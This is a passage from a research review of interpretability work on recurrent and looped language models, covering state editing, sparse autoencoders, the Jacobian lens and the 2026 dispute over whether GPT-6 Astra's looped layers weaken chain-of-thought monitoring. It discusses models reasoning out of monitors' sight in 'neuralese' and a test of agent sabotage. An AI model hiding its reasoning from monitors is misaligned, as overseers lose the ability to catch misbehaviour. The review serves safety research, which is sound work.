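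Tools for locating facts also transferred. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), researchers swapped internal values between runs to find where Mamba recalls a fact. As in transformers, middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. The researchers could also insert a new fact with a small edit to the weights at particular places. Others began to look for circuits, as in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which takes its task from earlier work on the transformer GPT-2.

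These tools transfer because they don't depend on how information moves between tokens. The hidden state also made one kind of steering easier. Paulo and colleagues subtracted RWKV's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French" and added half of the difference to the model's state once, just before its reply. With ordinary steering, they added a vector at every token. When they asked the edited model for a story about dogs, it wrote in French. Hidden states have the same size for every prompt, so researchers can subtract one from another even when the prompts differ in length. A transformer's attention cache, which stores its keys and values for earlier tokens, grows with the text.

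### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Sparse autoencoders also work on a recurrent model's residual stream. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, used them to compare a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of Mamba's 12,288 components, they looked for the Pythia component active at the most similar set of positions. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's components had a strong match.

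The evidence for this is weak. The researchers measured overlap as the number of positions where both components were active, divided by the number where at least one was. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and only after seeing these scores did they decide to count anything above 0.35 as strong. Two unrelated components that were each active at half of all positions would score 0.33 by chance. The researchers had no random baseline, and Pythia's larger dictionary of 32,768 components gave each Mamba component more possible matches.

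They also found a Mamba component that responded to timestamps, hyphens and slashes in web addresses, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after timestamps. They suggest that the fixed-size state forces Mamba to combine unrelated formatting features, but acknowledge that the smaller dictionary could have the same effect. An earlier study they cite used correlations to compare the same Mamba model with Pythia and also found broad agreement.

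### Components shaped like memory writes

A standard sparse autoencoder produces vectors, but each token writes a matrix, β k vᵀ, into a Gated DeltaNet state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore trains sparse autoencoders whose components are also products of two vectors. For a 128-by-128 matrix, such a component needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384, and it can replace one of the model's own writes.

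Young trained the main version on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B. To test it, Young removed the model's write at a position where a component was active, inserted the component at its learned strength and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this kept the model's final predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did. In layer 9, on a measure where 0 means no change, the median change was 0.40 with the component, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random component. So the components capture some of what the model wrote, but they're far from exact copies.

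Because the update rule is simple, Young could also derive how a small addition to the state should change the score of a word several tokens later:

change in score ≈ (share that survives the forget gates) × (match with the later query) × (match with the word's output vector)

For eight components in one part of layer 9, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes, without any fitted constants. When Young used it to choose what to write, the change was usually in the predicted direction, but the formula predicted its size poorly (a correlation of 0.16).

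Larger edits could change the text the model generated. Young wrote the chosen direction into three positions in a row, at three times the strength of a normal write. For target words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33% to 100%. Across all types of target word, it rose only from 8% to 25%, and words that didn't fit the context never appeared. Doubling the strength of this edit made it less effective.

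When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the components recurred. The proportions of different types of component stayed roughly the same, but a component labelled "proper nouns" in one run may have no counterpart in the next. This makes naming components more problematic than naming single hidden units, because hidden units are part of the network itself.

The method also failed on some other models. In one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, the components beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, although they reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model. Young attributes this to training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the whole state and need not produce components that match individual writes. On Mamba-2, with components adapted to its kind of write, the success rate was 88%, but the formula for word scores failed.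 In one test on RWKV-7, the success rate was 45%.

Attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributed to the output, also needed changes, which *DeltaTrace* (2026) covers. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, a token's contribution may pass through many later updates, so the method has to trace it back through each update and its gates.

### Reading words from the hidden state

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studies small Mamba models trained to recall pairs of items. Their raw state shows no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary reveals which items are paired. The Jacobian lens does something similar for large models trained on ordinary text.

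Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the lens for transformers. It uses a Jacobian, as fixed-point analysis does, but this one measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer at the same token and later ones. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

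word scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the residual stream, norm rescales the result as the model's final step does, and W is the model's output matrix. The highest-scoring words are those that h, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples in which editing these directions changed Claude's answer. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude normally answers 8. When researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

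Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to Mamba's hidden state by calculating the same average for changes in the state. (They had already applied the original lens to looped transformers.) Their main version includes effects that pass through later states of the same layer. They tested it on six kinds of task, each with a known intermediate concept that the lens should find, such as "Seattle" in a question about the Space Needle. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how highly the lens ranks the concept in its best layer. These are the results for Mamba-2:

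| Task | Residual stream | Hidden state | Both | Residual stream plus shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Mapping between languages | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correcting typos | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

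The hidden state scored higher than the residual stream on all six tasks. The last column is a control in which Wang and Reid shuffled the state's entries before reading it. The shuffled state also scored higher than the residual stream on four tasks, so part of the apparent gain on those four doesn't come from the state's contents. The real state scored higher than the shuffled one on every task, but the difference was tiny for poetry.

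Applying the lens to the hidden state can reveal information that it misses in the residual stream. In one example, Mamba-2 correctly continued the prompt "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern ..." with "Canada". At the end of "Needle", the lens found "Seattle" in both the residual stream and the hidden state. In one layer's state, "Seattle" then stayed in first place until the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

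The state doesn't always hold the intermediate concept in a readable form. Mamba-2 correctly gave the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, but "May" never reached the top 100 in the state. It did appear late in the residual stream.

Wang and Reid also gave the models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five in at least one layer. Towards the end of the list, the lens found an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1's state, 6.7 in Mamba-2's and 2.1 in the residual stream of a Pythia transformer. But Pythia can also retrieve earlier words from its attention cache, which the lens doesn't read. The count also depends on how many layers the researchers examine. For Mamba-1, it was only 0.3 when they used a small selection of layers, so the count doesn't measure how much the model retains.

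### Why a readable concept may not change the answer

Wang and Reid then tried to change the models' answers by editing the directions that the lens had found. In an easy test, the model only had to report the new concept, for instance "Brazil" instead of "Canada". In a harder test, it had to use the concept. For example, in a question about the language of an unnamed country, replacing the concept "Brazil" with "Mexico" should change the answer from Portuguese to Spanish.

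They first used an exchange, which measures how strongly the old and new concepts are present and swaps the two amounts. This backfires if the new concept is already the stronger one, because the swap weakens it. They therefore tried an edit that always pushes towards the new concept:

new state = state + |state · a| (b − a)

where a and b are the directions for the old and new concepts. In the table below, "reported" means that the new concept was among the model's five most likely next words. The edits changed the residual stream and hidden state together, or only the residual stream in Pythia, which has no recurrent state.

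| Model | Concept reported, exchange | Concept reported, new edit | Harder questions right without edits | Redirected answers, exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 19 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 20 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 25 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 27 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 49 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

The new edit made nearly all the recurrent models report the concept, but on the harder questions it often failed because the model answered with the concept itself. For example, when the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a scientist's first name, the correct answer was "Isaac", not "Newton". When the exchange failed, it usually left the original output unchanged.

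Wang and Reid don't identify the cause. One possible cause is that the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to produce a word. Strengthening such a direction may make the model output "Newton" without making later layers treat Newton as the person in the question. Many of the models were also too weak for a fair test, as most answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly before any edit. Recurrence is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the transformer Pythia did no better.

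Some edits to the hidden state did work. On Mamba-3, the new edit redirected 16 of 90 answers when the researchers applied it only to the hidden state, but none when they also edited the residual stream. An older version of the edit redirected 19, compared with 1 for a control direction. The hidden state can therefore influence the answer, but editing both places at once may override the step that uses the concept.

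### When Mamba fails to retrieve something

Recurrent language models are worse than transformers at looking up details in a long text. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) reports that two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters became less accurate on a phonebook task as the list grew, even though the prompt gave the name to look up before the list started. The models needed to store only one phone number, so the fixed size of the state should not have mattered. Researchers have usually blamed that fixed size for poor lookup, because the state can't hold everything in a long text.

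Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry greatly improved accuracy, more than doubling it for one model on long lists. The researchers could therefore compare two almost identical prompts and look for the point where processing went wrong.

They found it in the gates. A Mamba layer updates its state by

h(t) = e^(ΔA) h(t−1) + Δ B x(t)

where A is negative and the gate Δ controls both forgetting and writing. With A = −1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and writes little, while a gate of 3 keeps 5% and writes a lot. To store the right number, the model needs a large Δ at its ten digits and small ones at the entries that follow. Without the word "target", the gates distinguished poorly between the right entry and the others.

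To check that this caused the failure, Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits from the prompt with "target" into the prompt without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the unmarked prompt. Multiplying the gates at the correct digits by a constant made accuracy nearly perfect. This shows that the state has enough room to hold the digits, but it isn't a practical fix because it requires knowing where the answer is.

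The gates are wrong because they respond too late. Each layer computes Δ from the current token's representation, so the gate can't respond until that representation encodes that the token matters. With the word "target", a probe could detect this within one or two layers. Without it, detection took nearly ten layers to level off, and the gates lagged several layers further behind. By then, the signal had passed some of the layers whose writes mattered most. A model that is recurrent in time can therefore fail because it has too few feed-forward layers before the ones that store the information.

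In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also looked for a point where Mamba loses information. They identified layer 20 as a bottleneck in a model with 130 million parameters. They selected the parts of that layer's activity that varied most with Δ and mattered most for predictions, and multiplied them by 2 or 5. Similar edits to seven models improved results on six benchmarks by 8.27% on average, although the researchers had tuned the edits only on general text.

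The result is useful, but it doesn't identify a narrow bottleneck, because the selection included 668 of the layer's 768 parts. The researchers also trained a modified Mamba from scratch, which did better on long texts. They made seven changes at once, so the improvement doesn't show that the bottleneck was the problem.

### Hybrid models

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers matter for retrieval in hybrid models, even though the attention layers can look up earlier tokens. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. When they cut off the model's upper layers, its accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, an attention layer. The three recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) layers just before it determine what layer 19 looks up.

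Zeng and colleagues showed this by copying the output of those three layers at the last token of one prompt into another prompt with the same list but a different question. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Inserting the layers' recurrent state also redirected the answer. But when they removed the layers' output, accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated.

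Deleting the output of the first three recurrent layers reduced accuracy to about 1%, but replacing that output with a linear map applied to each token separately restored accuracy to 100%. The layers' memory was therefore unnecessary for this task, and a feed-forward layer could have done the same job.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1. After a model had read some text, the researchers kept either its whole attention cache or its whole recurrent state and discarded the other. With only the recurrent state, the model kept to the language, persona and tone set by the text, but could no longer report the value for a given key. With only the attention cache, it lost the language, persona and tone. This fits Zeng and colleagues' result, in which the recurrent layers formed the question and the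 attention layers looked up the answer.

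## What happens inside language models that loop their own layers?

Looped transformers repeat some of their layers on each token, which makes them recurrent in depth, whereas Mamba is recurrent in time. Their inner workings became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with looped layers.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

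Current language models solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back at the next step. Developers can read this text too. It's an incomplete record, but OpenAI has used it to catch misbehaviour while training a model. A looped model can do more computation between written words, so it has less need to write down intermediate results. The fear is that models will eventually reason in "neuralese", internal vectors that people can't reliably understand.

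The Information relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was just as alarmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 came out in 2023 and couldn't do much reasoning in a single step, so if Astra's steps are at most twice as deep, it should still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops its layers, but OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. A week later, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden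 Reasoning*.

Some critics object to any step that weakens monitoring, however small, because they want a norm that no company trades monitoring for performance. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* largely agrees with Pachocki that depth matters more than looping. It argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, since sharing weights limits what the model can compute. But it warns that OpenAI could have trained Astra with many loops and be using only a few for now. OpenAI could then add loops with almost no effort when competitors caught up, whereas designers fix a feed-forward model's depth when they build it.

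Counting layers may also understate what looping adds. Suppose a model must recall which country a landmark is in, and then that country's currency. If the layers that store currencies come before the layer where the country's name emerges, a feed-forward model runs them too early to look up the currency. A looped model can run them again, whereas a feed-forward model of the same total depth would have to store the currencies a second time, in later layers.

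### A separate fixed point for each layer

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's weights, so research on looped models uses smaller, open ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these, mostly on 256 school maths problems.

| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops in training | Input supplied again at each loop? | Does the state settle? |
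|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | no |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | yes |

Other researchers made the retrofitted Llama by adding a loop to an ordinary transformer and training it further. Huginn, Ouro and Parcae had loops from the start.

To see whether the state settles, Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far the residual stream at each layer was from its value in the final loop. This distance shrank quickly in three of the models, but in Ouro the state kept drifting.

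A settled state still moves within each loop. Imagine a loop with two layers acting on a single number, where the first layer halves it and the second adds 1. Starting from 10, we get:

| Loop | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 |

The number eventually goes from 2 to 1 and back to 2 in every loop. Each layer has its own fixed point, and the state passes through them in order. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point and prove that it must occur whenever the loop as a whole has a fixed point. If running all the layers on h gives h again, the state after the first layer also repeats one loop later.

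The paper also proves that attention must settle along with the state, because the change in a layer's attention pattern from one loop to the next can't exceed a constant times the change in its input. In practice, each layer's pattern was more similar to its own patterns in other loops than to those of other layers.

The retrofitted Llama has 14 distinct layers, but with 32 loops a token passes through 200, counting repeats. Once the hidden state has settled, an explanation of one loop also covers the loops that follow, which could save researchers a lot of work. It doesn't cover the early loops, where the state is still changing and the model may be doing most of its reasoning.

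### Why the input has to come back

The three models that settled all receive the original input again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Using a formula from Parcae's developers, we can write the update as

h(r+1) = A h(r) + B e + (output of the attention and feed-forward blocks)

where e is the input and A and B are matrices. In a looped transformer without injection, A simply copies the old state, and each loop adds something to it. If the addition were always 1, a state that started at 0 would go to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit.

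Suppose A halves the old state and B e adds 1 on each loop. Ignoring the other blocks, the state then moves towards 2 from any starting value, as in the two-layer example. Without the injected 1, it would shrink to 0 and lose the information about the question. Injection therefore lets the effect of the starting state fade while the effect of the input remains. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted models need this because they start their loops from random numbers, which should not affect the answer.

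For a matrix, the equivalent of "halves" is a spectral radius of 0.5. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and it must be below 1 for the linear part of the update to settle. Blayney and colleagues measured it in four trained models:

| Model | Spectral radius of A |
|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 |

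At 0.48, the slowest-decaying direction of A retains about 0.3% of its starting value after eight loops. The figure for Huginn is less informative because the formula doesn't strictly hold when a model rescales its residual stream, as Huginn does. For all four models, the calculation also leaves out the attention and feed-forward blocks, which could make the full update unstable even when A is stable.

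Blayney and colleagues also tested untrained 12-layer models to separate the effects of design from those of training. Every version was unstable without injection. Most settled when injection was added, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps did not. Ouro's drift could therefore have more than one cause.

One of the unstable versions looked stable on a common measure, the angle between successive states. Its state vector grew so long that each loop hardly changed the vector's direction. For example, adding a step of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns it by only 0.6 degrees, although the state still moves just as far with each loop.

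The clearest evidence on stability comes from an experiment on small Parcae models that differed in little except the value of A, which was replaced with a single number. The models were trained with 8 loops on average and never more than 16. When A was 1, the state kept growing and the model's predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. When A was 0.25, the state and the quality of the predictions remained steady up to 128 loops.

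Injection can also fail when the state cancels the input. For example, adding the input (1, 0) to the state (−1, 2) gives (0, 2), which has no component along the input. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, avoids this by removing the state's component along the input before adding the input. In the example, the state becomes (0, 2), and adding the input gives (1, 2). This method had lower prediction error than existing kinds of injection at every model size tested, from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

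### Each loop repeats the stages of a feed-forward model

Earlier researchers had found that a feed-forward transformer's layers work in rough stages. The first layers mix information between tokens, the middle ones build representations that are useful for other tasks, and the last ones refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop of a looped model usually goes through its own sequence of stages, instead of one sequence being spread over all the loops.

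A mixing score measures how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 when all attention goes to one token to 1 when it is spread evenly across all earlier tokens. Within each of Ouro's loops, this score rises and falls much as it does across the full depth of an ordinary Llama model, even though Ouro's developers trained it from scratch with loops. Parcae likewise resembles a version of itself trained with one loop. In models retrofitted with loops, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages of processing, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

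The researchers know of no feed-forward model whose pattern matches Huginn's. They attribute the difference to Huginn's repeated rescaling, which prevents the extremely large values that normally drive the stages. As evidence, they report that a feed-forward model's stages also changed when they removed the component that produces such values.

The stages remain a useful description only if they stay the same. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for more loops than it was trained with, its stages drifted from their usual pattern, while those of the retrofitted Llama stayed constant. Performance seems to follow a similar pattern, since the models' developers report that extra loops make Ouro worse but leave Huginn's results unchanged or improve them.

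### States that orbit or drift

Even in Huginn, not every token's state settles to a fixed point. Its developers, Geiping and colleagues, reported in 2025 that some tokens' states orbit and others drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues wrote a program to count these cases on a full set of maths questions. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point.

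The share of non-settling tokens rose to 0.14%, nearly all of it orbits, when the researchers prompted the model with the long description of Huginn's persona that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots. With meaningless filler of the same length, the share was 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. About 2.8% of questions contained at least one non-settling token under the persona prompt. The exact numbers depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose by eye, but non-settling tokens remained rare with every cutoff they tried.

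Rare tokens can still matter, for instance if the model works out an answer at those tokens. Nobody has shown what Huginn's orbits do. On simpler tasks, a state that changes from loop to loop can have a clear function. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) report finding a finite-state machine inside a looped transformer trained on parity. A researcher who looked only for a resting point would miss it.

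Their method traces the effect of training examples on individual loops. An existing technique estimates how much training on example z helped the model with example z′ by comparing the weight changes that the two examples call for:

influence = Σ η (gradient for z) · (gradient for z′)

The sum runs over saved versions of the model, and η is the size of the training step. In a looped model, the gradient for the shared weights is a sum with one term per loop, so Kaissis and colleagues can also split the influence by loop. This can reveal effects that cancel out in the total. If an example helps by 5 in the early loops and harms by 5 in the later ones, its total influence is zero.

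In a looped language model with 330 million parameters, influence grew by a roughly constant factor with each loop. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model represents how far through its loops it is. On Sudoku, they linked the benefit of extra loops to influence late in the computation.

### Do the later loops still compute anything?

If a state has settled, further loops only repeat the same cycle. Blayney and colleagues trained probes on Huginn's residual stream to pick the right answer to school science questions. The probes' accuracy rose steeply for about ten loops and then levelled off, although Huginn's developers trained the model with 32 loops on average.

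A state that is still moving may also have finished its useful work. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near a solution, the state of one model flips from side to side, and the state of the other spirals inwards. These oscillations fade slowly and hold up everything connected to them. A simplified version is

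u(r+1) = −0.95 u(r)

e(r+1) = 0.5 e(r) + u(r)

where u is the oscillation and e is the rest of the state. If both start at 1, e takes 83 loops to stay within 0.01 of zero. If we set u to 0 at the start, e takes only 7.

Park and Rusch did the same to the real models. When the state was close to the solution, they removed the oscillation once and let the model continue as normal. In the model that flips from side to side, the state settled sooner and gave the same answer, and the time saved closely matched what they had calculated from the Jacobian. The late loops had mostly just let the oscillation fade. But when they kept suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, the model solved puzzles less well. A researcher therefore can't tell from an oscillation's shape alone that it is useless.

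Late loops can also overwrite correct deductions or even undo a finished solution, which *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) calls "latent overthinking". To counter this, Liu adds a connection that keeps a running summary of earlier states and learns how much of each new update to accept. With it, a model with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. Later loops can therefore help if the design preserves earlier progress, at least on puzzles where a long chain of deductions leads to one answer.

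Ma found that the path to a fixed point matters less the closer the state gets to it. Normally, each loop stores its own attention keys and values for later tokens to look up. Near a fixed point, a model can keep only those from the last loop with almost no loss of accuracy, so later tokens hardly need the ones from earlier loops. This worked only with suitable training, and it failed in models that always trained with the same number of loops.

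### Reading the state between loops

A person monitoring the model might need the intermediate states even if later tokens don't. The simplest way to read them is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step early to see which word the state would produce. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that these predictions change in a cycle as the state passes through the looped layers. Blayney and colleagues later found that, on multiple-choice science questions, the predictions were most accurate towards the end of each loop.

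In Ouro, accuracy dropped after one loop ended and the next began, then recovered. Ouro has no layers after its loop, so every loop has to end with a state that is ready for output. The first layers of the next loop then turn that state back into something the model can work on. Low accuracy partway through a loop therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the answer. Probes, which can learn a different code, did best in the middle layers.

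*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact project, applied the logit lens and an adapted version of it to Huginn. Some intermediate states were readable, and in those the decoded answer changed step by step from wrong to right. This is encouraging for monitoring, but a monitor would need a way to identify the states it can't read, and seeing an answer improve doesn't explain why it improved.

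Wang and Reid have also applied the Jacobian lens to looped transformers. The lens relies on how small changes in the state affect later output, so its results can be misleading when the state settles. If each loop halves small changes, a change made in the second of ten loops shrinks to 0.4% of its size by the end. Because the lens rescales its result, it would still produce a ranked list of words, even though the state it read had almost no influence on the output. An edit to an early loop may fade in the same way unless researchers repeat it at every loop or change the injected input.

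Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that, even in ordinary transformers, noise from some token positions corrupts the lens's average. Their improved lens sorts states into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and in effect discards the groups that give poor readings. Grouping states by loop is an obvious choice for a looped model, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey did not test looped models.

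### Inkling 2 Mini

In November 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights, giving researchers a larger looped model to study. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes how its 24 layers form four blocks of six. The first and last blocks run once for each token and the two middle blocks run three times, so each token passes through 48 layers. In the company's tests, a version without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computation when running to match the looped model's results.

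A looped model doesn't necessarily write fewer tokens than its competitors. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling with Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same overall score. Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens, though it used much less computation because far fewer of its weights are active for each token. Isolating the effect of looping requires varying the number of loops within the same model.

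Thinking Machines trained a separate research model with looped layers and measured how much it could do without writing any reasoning. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports the result as a time horizon, a measure that Redwood Research explains in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers estimate how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, then find the length at which the model answers half the questions correctly. The research model's horizon was 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers and 37 seconds with three.

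If the research model has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, going from one pass to three doubles its depth, from 24 layers to 48. The horizon grew slightly more, by a factor of 2.3. This gives a rough sense of what Pachocki's "factor of two" might mean, although extra depth may help small and large models differently.

On a test of reasoning that needs many steps in sequence, the research model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. At least for this model, the result supports the worry that a company could increase unwritten reasoning after training just by raising the number of loops.

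Thinking Machines found that more loops improved results on tests with long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge. This fits the idea that looping gives a model more chances to use the facts in its weights without adding new ones.

As the number of loops rose, the research model's written reasoning became shorter but remained legible. Legible reasoning can still be incomplete, because if a model does three steps in its loops and writes down only the fourth, a reader can understand the text and miss most of the reasoning. Thinking Machines also tested whether more loops made the model more likely to sabotage tasks when working as an agent, and found no upward trend.
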